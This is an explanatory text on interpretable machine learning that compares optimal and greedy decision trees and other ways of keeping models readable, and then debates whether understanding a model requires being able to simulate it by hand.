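Designers usually try several values of λ and keep the one whose tree predicts best on held-out data. That tree may still be too large for a reader to follow, so a designer who wants a readable tree may have to set λ higher and accept more errors.

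### Searching for the best small tree

Pruning can remove tests but can't replace a badly chosen root. Optimal tree algorithms instead search for the best tree of any shape within a size limit.

An algorithm can search an enormous number of possible trees without building each one. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 100 × 99 × 99 = 980,100 full trees of depth two. But once the root is fixed, the best test on one branch doesn't depend on the test on the other, so the algorithm can choose them separately with only 100 × (99 + 99) = 19,800 checks.

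It can also reuse its results. Applicants who have missed a payment and have high savings form the same group whichever test comes first, so the algorithm has to find the best subtree for them only once. This approach is called dynamic programming. It has made optimal trees practical for datasets with hundreds of thousands of cases, according to van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*

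Van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal and greedy trees on 109 real datasets and found that the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. Earlier studies had disagreed about accuracy, mainly because some limited the depth of the greedy trees and others didn't. Without a limit, a greedy tree can match or beat an optimal one, but it needs more leaves to do so. More training data didn't close the gap in size. The main benefit of optimal trees is therefore their small size, although the researchers used the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability and did not test readers.

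In 1995, Murthy and Salzberg generated artificial data from known trees and had a greedy algorithm try to recover them. The average path in the greedy trees was close to the ideal length, but the longest path was about twice the ideal length. This suggests that greedy search adds little work for someone following a typical case, but more for someone following an unusual one.

Optimal search compares whole trees, so it can also minimise errors directly instead of relying on a measure like Gini impurity. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees did best when the search used the same measure as the final evaluation.

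Park and colleagues compared SPLIT, a nearly optimal method, with the greedy algorithm CART on 21 datasets. SPLIT's trees were smaller, with 6.1 leaves on average compared with 10.3, but their balanced accuracy was only 0.790, compared with 0.822. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each outcome, so a tree that always predicts the same outcome scores 0.5. Three datasets account for almost nine-tenths of the gap, and on those SPLIT scored between 0.515 and 0.604. It probably favoured the more common outcome, which helps ordinary accuracy but not balanced accuracy, and this mismatch may explain the poor result.

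This can't be the whole explanation, because SPLIT also had lower ordinary accuracy than CART when Upadhya and Cohen compared them on 26 datasets (80.3% against 85.2%). SPLIT chooses from a limited set of cut-offs for numerical features, which may have reduced its accuracy. DPDT, which also looks beyond the next test, reached 86.2% in the same comparison.

Claims of optimality also need checking. In *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation*, He (2025) reports that two published algorithms that supposedly solve the same problem returned trees with clearly different scores on the same data. The paper suggests that one of them may not search every possible tree. It also points out that trees with the same score can make different predictions. The loan tree shows this at λ = 0.02, where four versions tie for the best score.

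### Fewer features on each path

A small tree can still have paths with unnecessary tests, as Izza and colleagues showed. Some methods therefore try to simplify the paths themselves.

*Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) defines a path's explanation size as the number of different features it tests. Suppose a path applies to applicants with savings over 2,000, debt over 40% of income and savings of no more than 9,000. It has three tests but an explanation size of two, because the reader can combine the savings tests into a single range.

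The SER-DT algorithm chooses tests largely by Gini impurity, but it slightly favors features already on the path by multiplying their impurity by 0.97. If a new feature would give an impurity of 0.300 and one already on the path would give 0.305, SER-DT adjusts the 0.305 to 0.296 and uses the old feature again.

On 20 datasets, with depth limited to six, SER-DT's paths used 2.93 different features on average, compared with 3.97 for CART. On a dataset about credit card defaults, SER-DT used 1.45 and CART 4.29, with almost no difference in accuracy. Average accuracy across all the datasets was 82.3% for SER-DT and 82.2% for CART. However, SER-DT was 7.3 percentage points more accurate on one dataset, and on the other 19 it was about 0.3 points less accurate on average. In a later comparison, Upadhya and Cohen also found a small loss of accuracy, up to 0.7 points depending on the depth.

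Using fewer features could in principle make paths much longer, since the tree may have to test the same feature many times. Souza and colleagues prove a limit on this cost. If the shallowest tree that classifies all n training cases correctly has depth d, there is also a correct tree that keeps the largest explanation size as small as possible and has a depth of at most

2d + log₂ n

For 1,024 cases and a depth of 5, the limit is 20, which still allows some very long paths. But in the experiments, SER-DT's paths were shorter on average than CART's.

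SER-DT favors trees that test the same feature repeatedly, while Upadhya and Cohen regard repeated tests as an obstacle to understanding. Both views are plausible, because a reader can easily combine two savings tests in a row but may overlook the repetition when other tests separate them. Software could help by displaying each path as a list of features and ranges.

### Training a network to resemble a small tree

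Path length can also guide the training of a neural network. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, penalise a network when it would take a long time to step through a decision tree that imitates it. The penalty works like this:

1. Record the network's predictions for a set of cases.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions.
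3. Calculate the average number of tests that a case goes through in the tree.
4. Add λ times this average to the network's prediction error, and train the network to reduce the total.

A tiny change in the network's weights can leave the tree unchanged or suddenly add a branch, so the path length has no smooth slope that the training algorithm can use. The researchers therefore train another small network to estimate the path length from the weights, and use its estimate as the penalty.

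They applied the method to speech recognition and to predictions about patients with sepsis or HIV. When the trees imitating the networks were equally simple, networks trained with their penalty were more accurate than networks trained with the usual penalties on large weights. Decision trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than the networks.

A small tree that matched the network on every case would be just as accurate as the network. That last result therefore means that either the directly trained trees were worse than they needed to be, or the imitating tree sometimes disagrees with the network. In the second case, a doctor who follows the tree is simulating an approximation of the network. The penalty makes a good approximation easier to find, but the tree is still a post hoc explanation unless the hospital uses it to make the predictions.

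### Shallower trees with harder tests

Upadhya and Cohen's trees shorten paths another way, by letting one test send several separate ranges of a feature down the same branch. For example, a test could send applicants under 25 and those over 70 down one branch and everyone else down the other. The algorithm first cuts a feature into ranges, then moves the ranges between branches to lower the impurity.

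With trees of depth four, this raised average accuracy across the datasets from 82.3% for CART to 83.7%. Allowing three branches per test raised it to 85.9%, though such trees can have many more leaves. One of the published trees, for eye-movement data, has three tests that would each require at least three additional tests in an ordinary tree.

They also tried tests that use two features at once, which the reader sees as a coloured map. On two datasets, depth-two trees with these tests performed about as well as depth-six trees from rival methods, which also used two features per test.

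Park and colleagues cut each feature into consecutive ranges, with one branch for each range. To see what the extra branches contributed, they trained trees with the same depth limit and almost the same settings, changing only the maximum number of branches:

| Maximum branches per test | Balanced accuracy | Average tests per case | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.820 | 3.22 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 3.12 | 16.0 |
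| 4 | 0.832 | 3.09 | 23.3 |

The extra branches barely shortened the paths. A third branch improved accuracy but added leaves, and a fourth added leaves without improving accuracy. In the main comparison, the trees for one dataset about telescope images averaged 77 leaves, while CART's averaged about 15.

Counting tests also leaves out some of the reader's work. A test with three ranges has two cut-offs, and a reader who checks them in order needs one comparison for the first range and two for either of the others. A path with three such tests can take six comparisons. But if the ranges appear on a labelled scale, the reader may find the right one at a glance.

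Neither group tested its trees on people, and both leave this to future work. Upadhya and Cohen accept that their tests may be harder to understand than a single cut-off. Existing experiments don't show how readable such trees are either, because Piltaver and colleagues kept the number of branches per test the same when they compared depths.

How readable a tree stays probably depends on the kind of test it uses. Merging several cut-offs for one feature into a single labelled scale should help, because the reader would otherwise have to combine them. A map of two features is harder to read, since the reader has to find a point on it and can't easily put the boundary into words. Trees with many branches may also be hard to take in, because people's ratings of whole trees closely followed the number of leaves.

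### Dividing a problem into named parts

In the early 1980s, Alen Shapiro, Tim Niblett and Donald Michie worked on rules for chess endgames. An algorithm could learn a tree that classified positions, but for a difficult endgame the single tree was too complicated for chess players to understand. In their solution, structured induction, an expert divided the problem before the algorithm started learning.

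In one chess endgame, a pawn is one square from promotion and the opponent has a rook. The expert breaks the main question, which side comes out ahead, into smaller ones, such as whether the side with the rook can delay the promotion. The algorithm learns a small tree for each smaller question from a separate set of examples. The tree for the main question then uses the answers as features.

Each part learns from examples of its own concept, so its name is more trustworthy than that of a neural module trained only on the final answer. However, an expert has to spend time choosing the concepts and supplying the examples.

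Dividing the lender's model for pairs of warning signs makes it far easier to survey, but no quicker to execute. A single tree for ten pairs needs 2,046 tests. With structured induction, each pair gets its own tree with two tests, and a main tree checks the ten pairs in turn, for a total of 30 tests. But classifying an applicant who has exactly one sign from each pair may still take all 30, while the longest path in the single tree has only 20.

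The named concepts also add to the reader's work. Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slowed people down more than extra rules did. Chess players already know many of the ideas an expert would name, but a loan applicant would have to learn what a lender means by "overstretched". Mistakes in the separate parts can add up too.

*Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) divides a model without naming any concepts. It puts several small trees in sequence and stops at the first one that gives a positive classification. The reader sees only the path through that tree, which shortened explanations of positive cases by more than 40%. A negative case is harder to explain because the reader has to know why every tree failed to classify it as positive.

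### Separate trees for separate regions

An expert can also divide the cases instead of the question. Wu and colleagues extended their penalty so that a network resembles a different small tree for each of several predefined groups of cases. They point out that doctors in intensive care don't expect the same treatment rules to apply to every category of patient, so surgical and non-surgical patients could have separate trees.

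This gives the network more freedom than forcing it to resemble one small tree everywhere. It also suits a reader who works in only one region. If five hospital units each have a tree with eight leaves, a nurse in one unit needs to know only eight leaves, but an inspector of all five needs to know 40. To check whether two units would treat the same patient differently, the inspector may have to compare up to 64 pairs of leaves.

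### Adding small trees together

A sum of trees scores each case by adding up one number from each tree. Suppose a missed payment combined with low savings adds 20 points to an applicant's risk score, and a recent job loss combined with high debt adds 15. Each effect needs a tree with two tests and three leaves, so the sum has six leaves. A single tree would need nine, because it must repeat the second effect's tests at each leaf for the first. With five such effects, the sum would have 15 leaves and the single tree would have 243.

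*Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that learns these models. At each step, it either adds a test to an existing tree or starts a new tree, whichever reduces the error more. It stops when the total number of tests reaches a limit.

To compute a prediction from a sum of trees, the reader has to follow a path through every tree and keep a running total. If no two trees share a feature, changing one feature affects only one tree, so the reader can interpret each tree on its own, like a term in a GAM. If trees share features, reading one alone can be misleading, as with a GAM's pair terms.

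Even when the trees share no features, their combination can be hard to take in as a whole. Ten trees with four leaves each have 40 leaves in total, but a case reaches one leaf in each tree, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If the lender rejects everyone whose total exceeds a threshold, a reader could memorize all ten trees and still have no short description of who gets rejected.

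## Does understanding a model require being able to simulate it?

Whether a reader who has memorised all ten trees understands the lender's model depends on what understanding requires. One strict argument runs:

1. To understand a model is to grasp how it produces its outputs.
2. To grasp this, a person must be able to carry out the process in a reasonable time.
3. People can do this only with small models.
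4. So people can understand only small models.

The second premise comes from Lipton's account of simulatability. But he presents simulatability as the strictest of several senses of transparency, so he doesn't claim that large models are beyond all understanding.

The first premise covers only one kind of understanding. Räz distinguishes knowing what a model predicts for different inputs from knowing how it calculates those predictions and knowing why they fit the world. The tiny network on the worksheet and the three-test tree both predict "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. Someone can know what they predict without knowing whether the network or the tree is in use. Räz argues that knowing what a model predicts matters to more people than the other two kinds of understanding, because nobody can challenge a decision without knowing what it is.

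### Carrying out the steps without grasping them

A clerk could fill in the worksheet without ever noticing the network's pattern, so understanding the network involves more than executing it. Execution could still be necessary for understanding, as the premise holds, but the other part of understanding may be possible without execution.

Chess engines suggest that a person can understand a model without being able to simulate it. A simple engine tries each legal move, then each reply, up to a fixed number of moves. It scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. If the engine examined ten million positions, a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than three years to reproduce one move. Yet someone who knows the method can explain why the engine gives up a queen to force checkmate two moves later. They can also predict that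 an engine looking six moves ahead may miss a trap that closes on the seventh.

A defender of the strict argument could drop the time limit. In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Barnett distinguishes "decision simulatability", the ability to step through a procedure and reach the same output, from "theory simulatability". To test theory simulatability, a person studies the algorithm for a few hours, gives back all the information about it, and then must run it by hand with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves in a game by playing out many sample continuations, passes because a person can remember the procedure, while an ordinary neural network fails because nobody could remember its weights.

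Taking the information away helps because it stops people from passing by copying numbers, as the clerk does. But the test fails some models that people understand fairly well, such as a GAM with 200 readable curves that nobody could redraw from memory. Other systems pass only in part. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined tree search with neural networks, so a person could learn how it searches but not how its networks evaluate a position.

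### What people grasp in different kinds of model

Räz uses two tests from the philosophy of science for whether people grasp a model. The first is the extent to which they can reason about it, manipulate it and say what would happen if something were different. The second is whether they can anticipate its general behaviour without calculating. The second test directly contradicts the strict argument, in which calculation is essential.

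Nobody could work through a linear model with 5,000 features by hand in a reasonable time, but its form alone shows that the features don't interact and that the same change in a feature always has the same effect. Räz accepts that people may lose their overall picture of a linear model as the number of features grows, but he finds it implausible that the model becomes completely uninterpretable just because nobody can draw it.

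People rely on a tree's diagram, which helps only while the tree is small. The strict argument is therefore more convincing for trees than for linear models.

People grasp a GAM in two stages, first from its formula and then from the plots of its terms. Räz finds the same two stages in multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which builds a model from bent lines and their products. A reader can group the terms to see which features act alone and which act in pairs or larger combinations. MARS adds up terms, as a linear model does, and divides the range of a feature, as a tree does. Its measure of complexity penalises both extra terms and extra bends, and Räz finds no theoretical reason for any particular balance between the two.

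Räz concludes that a model becomes harder to interpret as it gets more features, more parameters, or more complicated curves or interactions. These can't be combined into one scale. A small tree may contain interactions between three or four features, which would be hard to read in an additive model. The tree can still be easy to follow because each interaction is a sequence of yes-or-no answers. Size matters, but there is no single point at which understanding stops. Räz reaches this view by analysing the models' mathematical form, not by testing readers, so it is better evidence of what a person could grasp than of what most people do.

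### Can a model that people can follow outperform them?

Barnett also objects that simulatability limits a model's performance. He argues that if a person can step through a model's procedure and reach the same decisions, the model must be at human level or below. Otherwise a person could beat a powerful game-playing program just by simulating it.

The objection doesn't account for the difference between following a rule and finding it. The drugs and medical conditions in the data behind the seven-line stroke list form about 8.6 million pairs. A doctor can apply the list but couldn't check all those pairs against thousands of patient records. Barnett is right in the sense that a doctor who has the list can match its predictions. But the ceiling is then what people can do with the rule, which may be far above what they could do without it.

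*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) examines how American judges decide which defendants to release before trial. A rule that used only a defendant's age and previous failures to appear in court performed almost identically to a random forest with 64 features. For nearly every judge, the researchers found a statistical rule that would have released more defendants while fewer failed to appear. The rules did better partly because they were consistent, whereas some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only half. These results are estimates, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court. The judges may also have been weighing other risks, such as new crimes.

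Donald Michie, who worked on the chess endgame rules, proposed in 1988 that machine learning should aim to improve people's performance. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his scheme, a weak learner improves its predictions with more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people, who then do better than they could by studying the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues reported the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning in 2018. Their participants could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a machine had learned.

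Later studies show how easily this can fail. Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-person games. People given a machine-learned theory did significantly better than those who learned alone if the theory fell within a "cognitive window", roughly the range of theories people can take in and use, and significantly worse if it fell outside. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared three ways of learning a strategy for choosing informative examples: alone, with explanations generated by a language model, or with short explanations by experts. It concludes that the generated explanations are not yet good enough for teaching, and that automatic measures of their quality did not match how much people learned.

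The reply to Barnett therefore holds only where a short rule captures most of what can be known. That seems to be true of court appearances, which nobody can predict very well, but not of Go, as far as anyone knows. *Learning to Play* (2026) classes AlphaGo as only weak by Michie's standard, because it played brilliantly without stating or teaching what it had learned. People have since picked up new ideas by studying such programs' games, but no one has found a set of rules that lets a person play at the same level, so Barnett's ceiling applies to tasks like this.

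### Understanding by parts, and what it leaves out

People can understand some things about large models even if they can execute only small ones. A doctor can understand what the asthma term does in a GAM with thousands of terms. Researchers who read one circuit in a weight-sparse network used it to predict the whole model's mistakes. A person can also understand a system like the chess engine at a higher level of description, by knowing what each stage contributes and ignoring the individual calculations.

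It is hard to know whether a higher-level description of a model is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a disagreement about what researchers should look for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a neural network to discover the one true algorithm inside it. Critics doubt that this is feasible and prefer to judge an explanation by how useful it is for a particular purpose. In their view, a doctor and an engineer could need different explanations of the same network, and neither explanation would have to be complete. The paper recommends that researchers state the task, report the remaining uncertainty and test their explanations against a null hypothesis. One such test is whether the same method produces an equally convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing.

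Some questions concern the whole model, such as whether a lender's tree ever rejects anyone with high savings. Software can answer this reliably, even for a large tree, by quickly checking every path. The equivalent check is usually impractical for a large neural network, and a person who understands a hundred of its circuits can infer little about what the rest of the network might do.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that when a model is too complex for anyone to comprehend, it becomes harder to establish the conditions under which the model is reliable and to find out why it gave one result and not another. Its examples include physical simulations of the gas around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. The paper counts these simulations as opaque even though physicists know the equations behind them and so understand them at a high level.

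Similarly, no single person understands an aircraft in full detail. Engineers can still build one because they design the parts to interact in limited, documented ways, so one team can rely on another's knowledge. Understanding a model by its parts is safest when the model has this kind of structure, as a GAM without pair terms does. In an ordinary neural network, people have to discover the interactions after training and can't be sure they have found them all.

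### The case for readable models in high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues that when a decision can take away someone's freedom or harm their health, the people involved must be able to check it, and they can rely fully on an explanation only if it is the model itself. Her argument does not depend on the strict argument being right.

People who use a model's prediction also need to combine it with facts outside the database. COMPAS, for instance, doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. If the model were transparent, they would see the omission and know to consider the crime separately.

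Simple models are also less exposed to clerical mistakes. If each of 130 inputs to COMPAS has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, independently of the others, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. For a model with three inputs, the figure is about 3%.

All this would matter less if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin argues that they usually aren't, and that reading a model often helps people make it more accurate. In her team's work on the New York power grid, engineers could comment on the simple models, which helped the team find faults in the data and improve its predictions. In a 2018 competition on credit risk, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but a readable additive model performed just as well.

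Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Her argument goes like this:

1. When outcomes are partly random, a flexible model tends to fit the randomness in its training cases and does worse on new ones.
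2. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, and find that many of them perform about equally well.
3. If simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, such a large set of good models probably includes some that people can read.

The argument shows that a good readable model is likely to exist, but it may be hard to find. Rudin also limits the argument to noisy problems, where even the best model makes many errors. She accepts that neural networks dominate image recognition and language, but attributes this to a lack of noise in these problems, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. This explanation is less convincing for language, because the next word is often uncertain, yet neural networks predict it far better than any readable model. A condition from her earlier paper may matter more, that each feature, such as age, is meaningful on its own,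 unlike a single pixel.

The accuracy claim also concerns interpretable models in general, not simulatable ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin co-wrote, says accuracy and sparsity almost always trade off to some extent, especially in extremely small models. It counts GAMs and some neural networks as interpretable. Those networks compare parts of an image with learned examples, and people can't execute them by hand. Rudin could therefore be right about accuracy even if limiting a model to what one person can simulate often makes it less accurate.

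*Transparent AI* (2025) partly supports her claim. It agrees that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes when the relationships in the data are fairly simple, but expects a larger gap when the data has very many features or subtle patterns. It adds that some loss of accuracy may be justified in medicine, lending and criminal justice.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) measures how much accuracy is lost by using readable rules, with data on 21,574 kidneys from deceased donors. The rules decide the cases they can settle and leave the rest to XGBoost, an ensemble of trees. For the kidneys where the rules were most certain, they predicted essentially as well as XGBoost. Most of the extra error came from kidneys where the rules were less certain. The paper acknowledges an overall trade-off and cautions that predicting past outcomes well isn't enough to make good recommendations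 in future. Its design suggests a compromise in which people can check the rules for the clear cases and examine the others more closely.

Rudin's earlier paper considers a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. It also considers a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to defend because it makes sense whether or not Rudin is right about accuracy. If interpretable methods are much less accurate, the reported results will show that.

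### Meeting the same aims by other means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a goal. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, she argues that the concept is unclear and that people mostly want interpretability for other ends, such as fairness or privacy, so they should focus on those ends and be open to any method that achieves them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes her as writing that treating interpretability as the problem "artificially constrains the solution space".

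People can check a model without being able to simulate it. A lender who worries about discrimination can compare error rates between groups, and a hospital can test a model in a clinical trial, as it would a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Lipton points out that human beings aren't transparent in any of his senses either. Patients rely on doctors because of their training, their record and the chance of a second opinion, though nobody can simulate a doctor's brain. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues even found that people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes.

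Räz replies that a concept can take different forms without being unclear. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, but they can still check whether each proof is correct. Similarly, one can say precisely what people understand about a linear model and what they understand about a tree. This answers the complaint about clarity well, but it doesn't show that interpretability is worth having when another method would achieve the same aim.

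A better reply is that tests find only the problems someone thought to test for. A pneumonia model with the asthma pattern would have scored well on held-out patients, because the pattern held for them too. A clinical trial might have exposed the danger, but only by sending some patients with asthma home. A doctor could see the pattern on the GAM's graph. Lipton similarly says that people demand interpretability when a model's formal objective doesn't match what they care about in practice. For example, a company usually can't write down everything it means by an ethical hiring decision, so it can't test for that directly.

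Krishnan's advice is therefore strongest when people can state and measure their aim, and weakest when they don't know what might be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts the practical part of this advice, saying that researchers should compare interpretability with alternative methods in every application to safety. It cites critics who complain that researchers have often failed to do this. In a simple comparison, researchers could plant several false patterns like the asthma one in a set of medical records, train a GAM on them, and see whether doctors who read its graphs find more of the patterns than statisticians who can only test its predictions.
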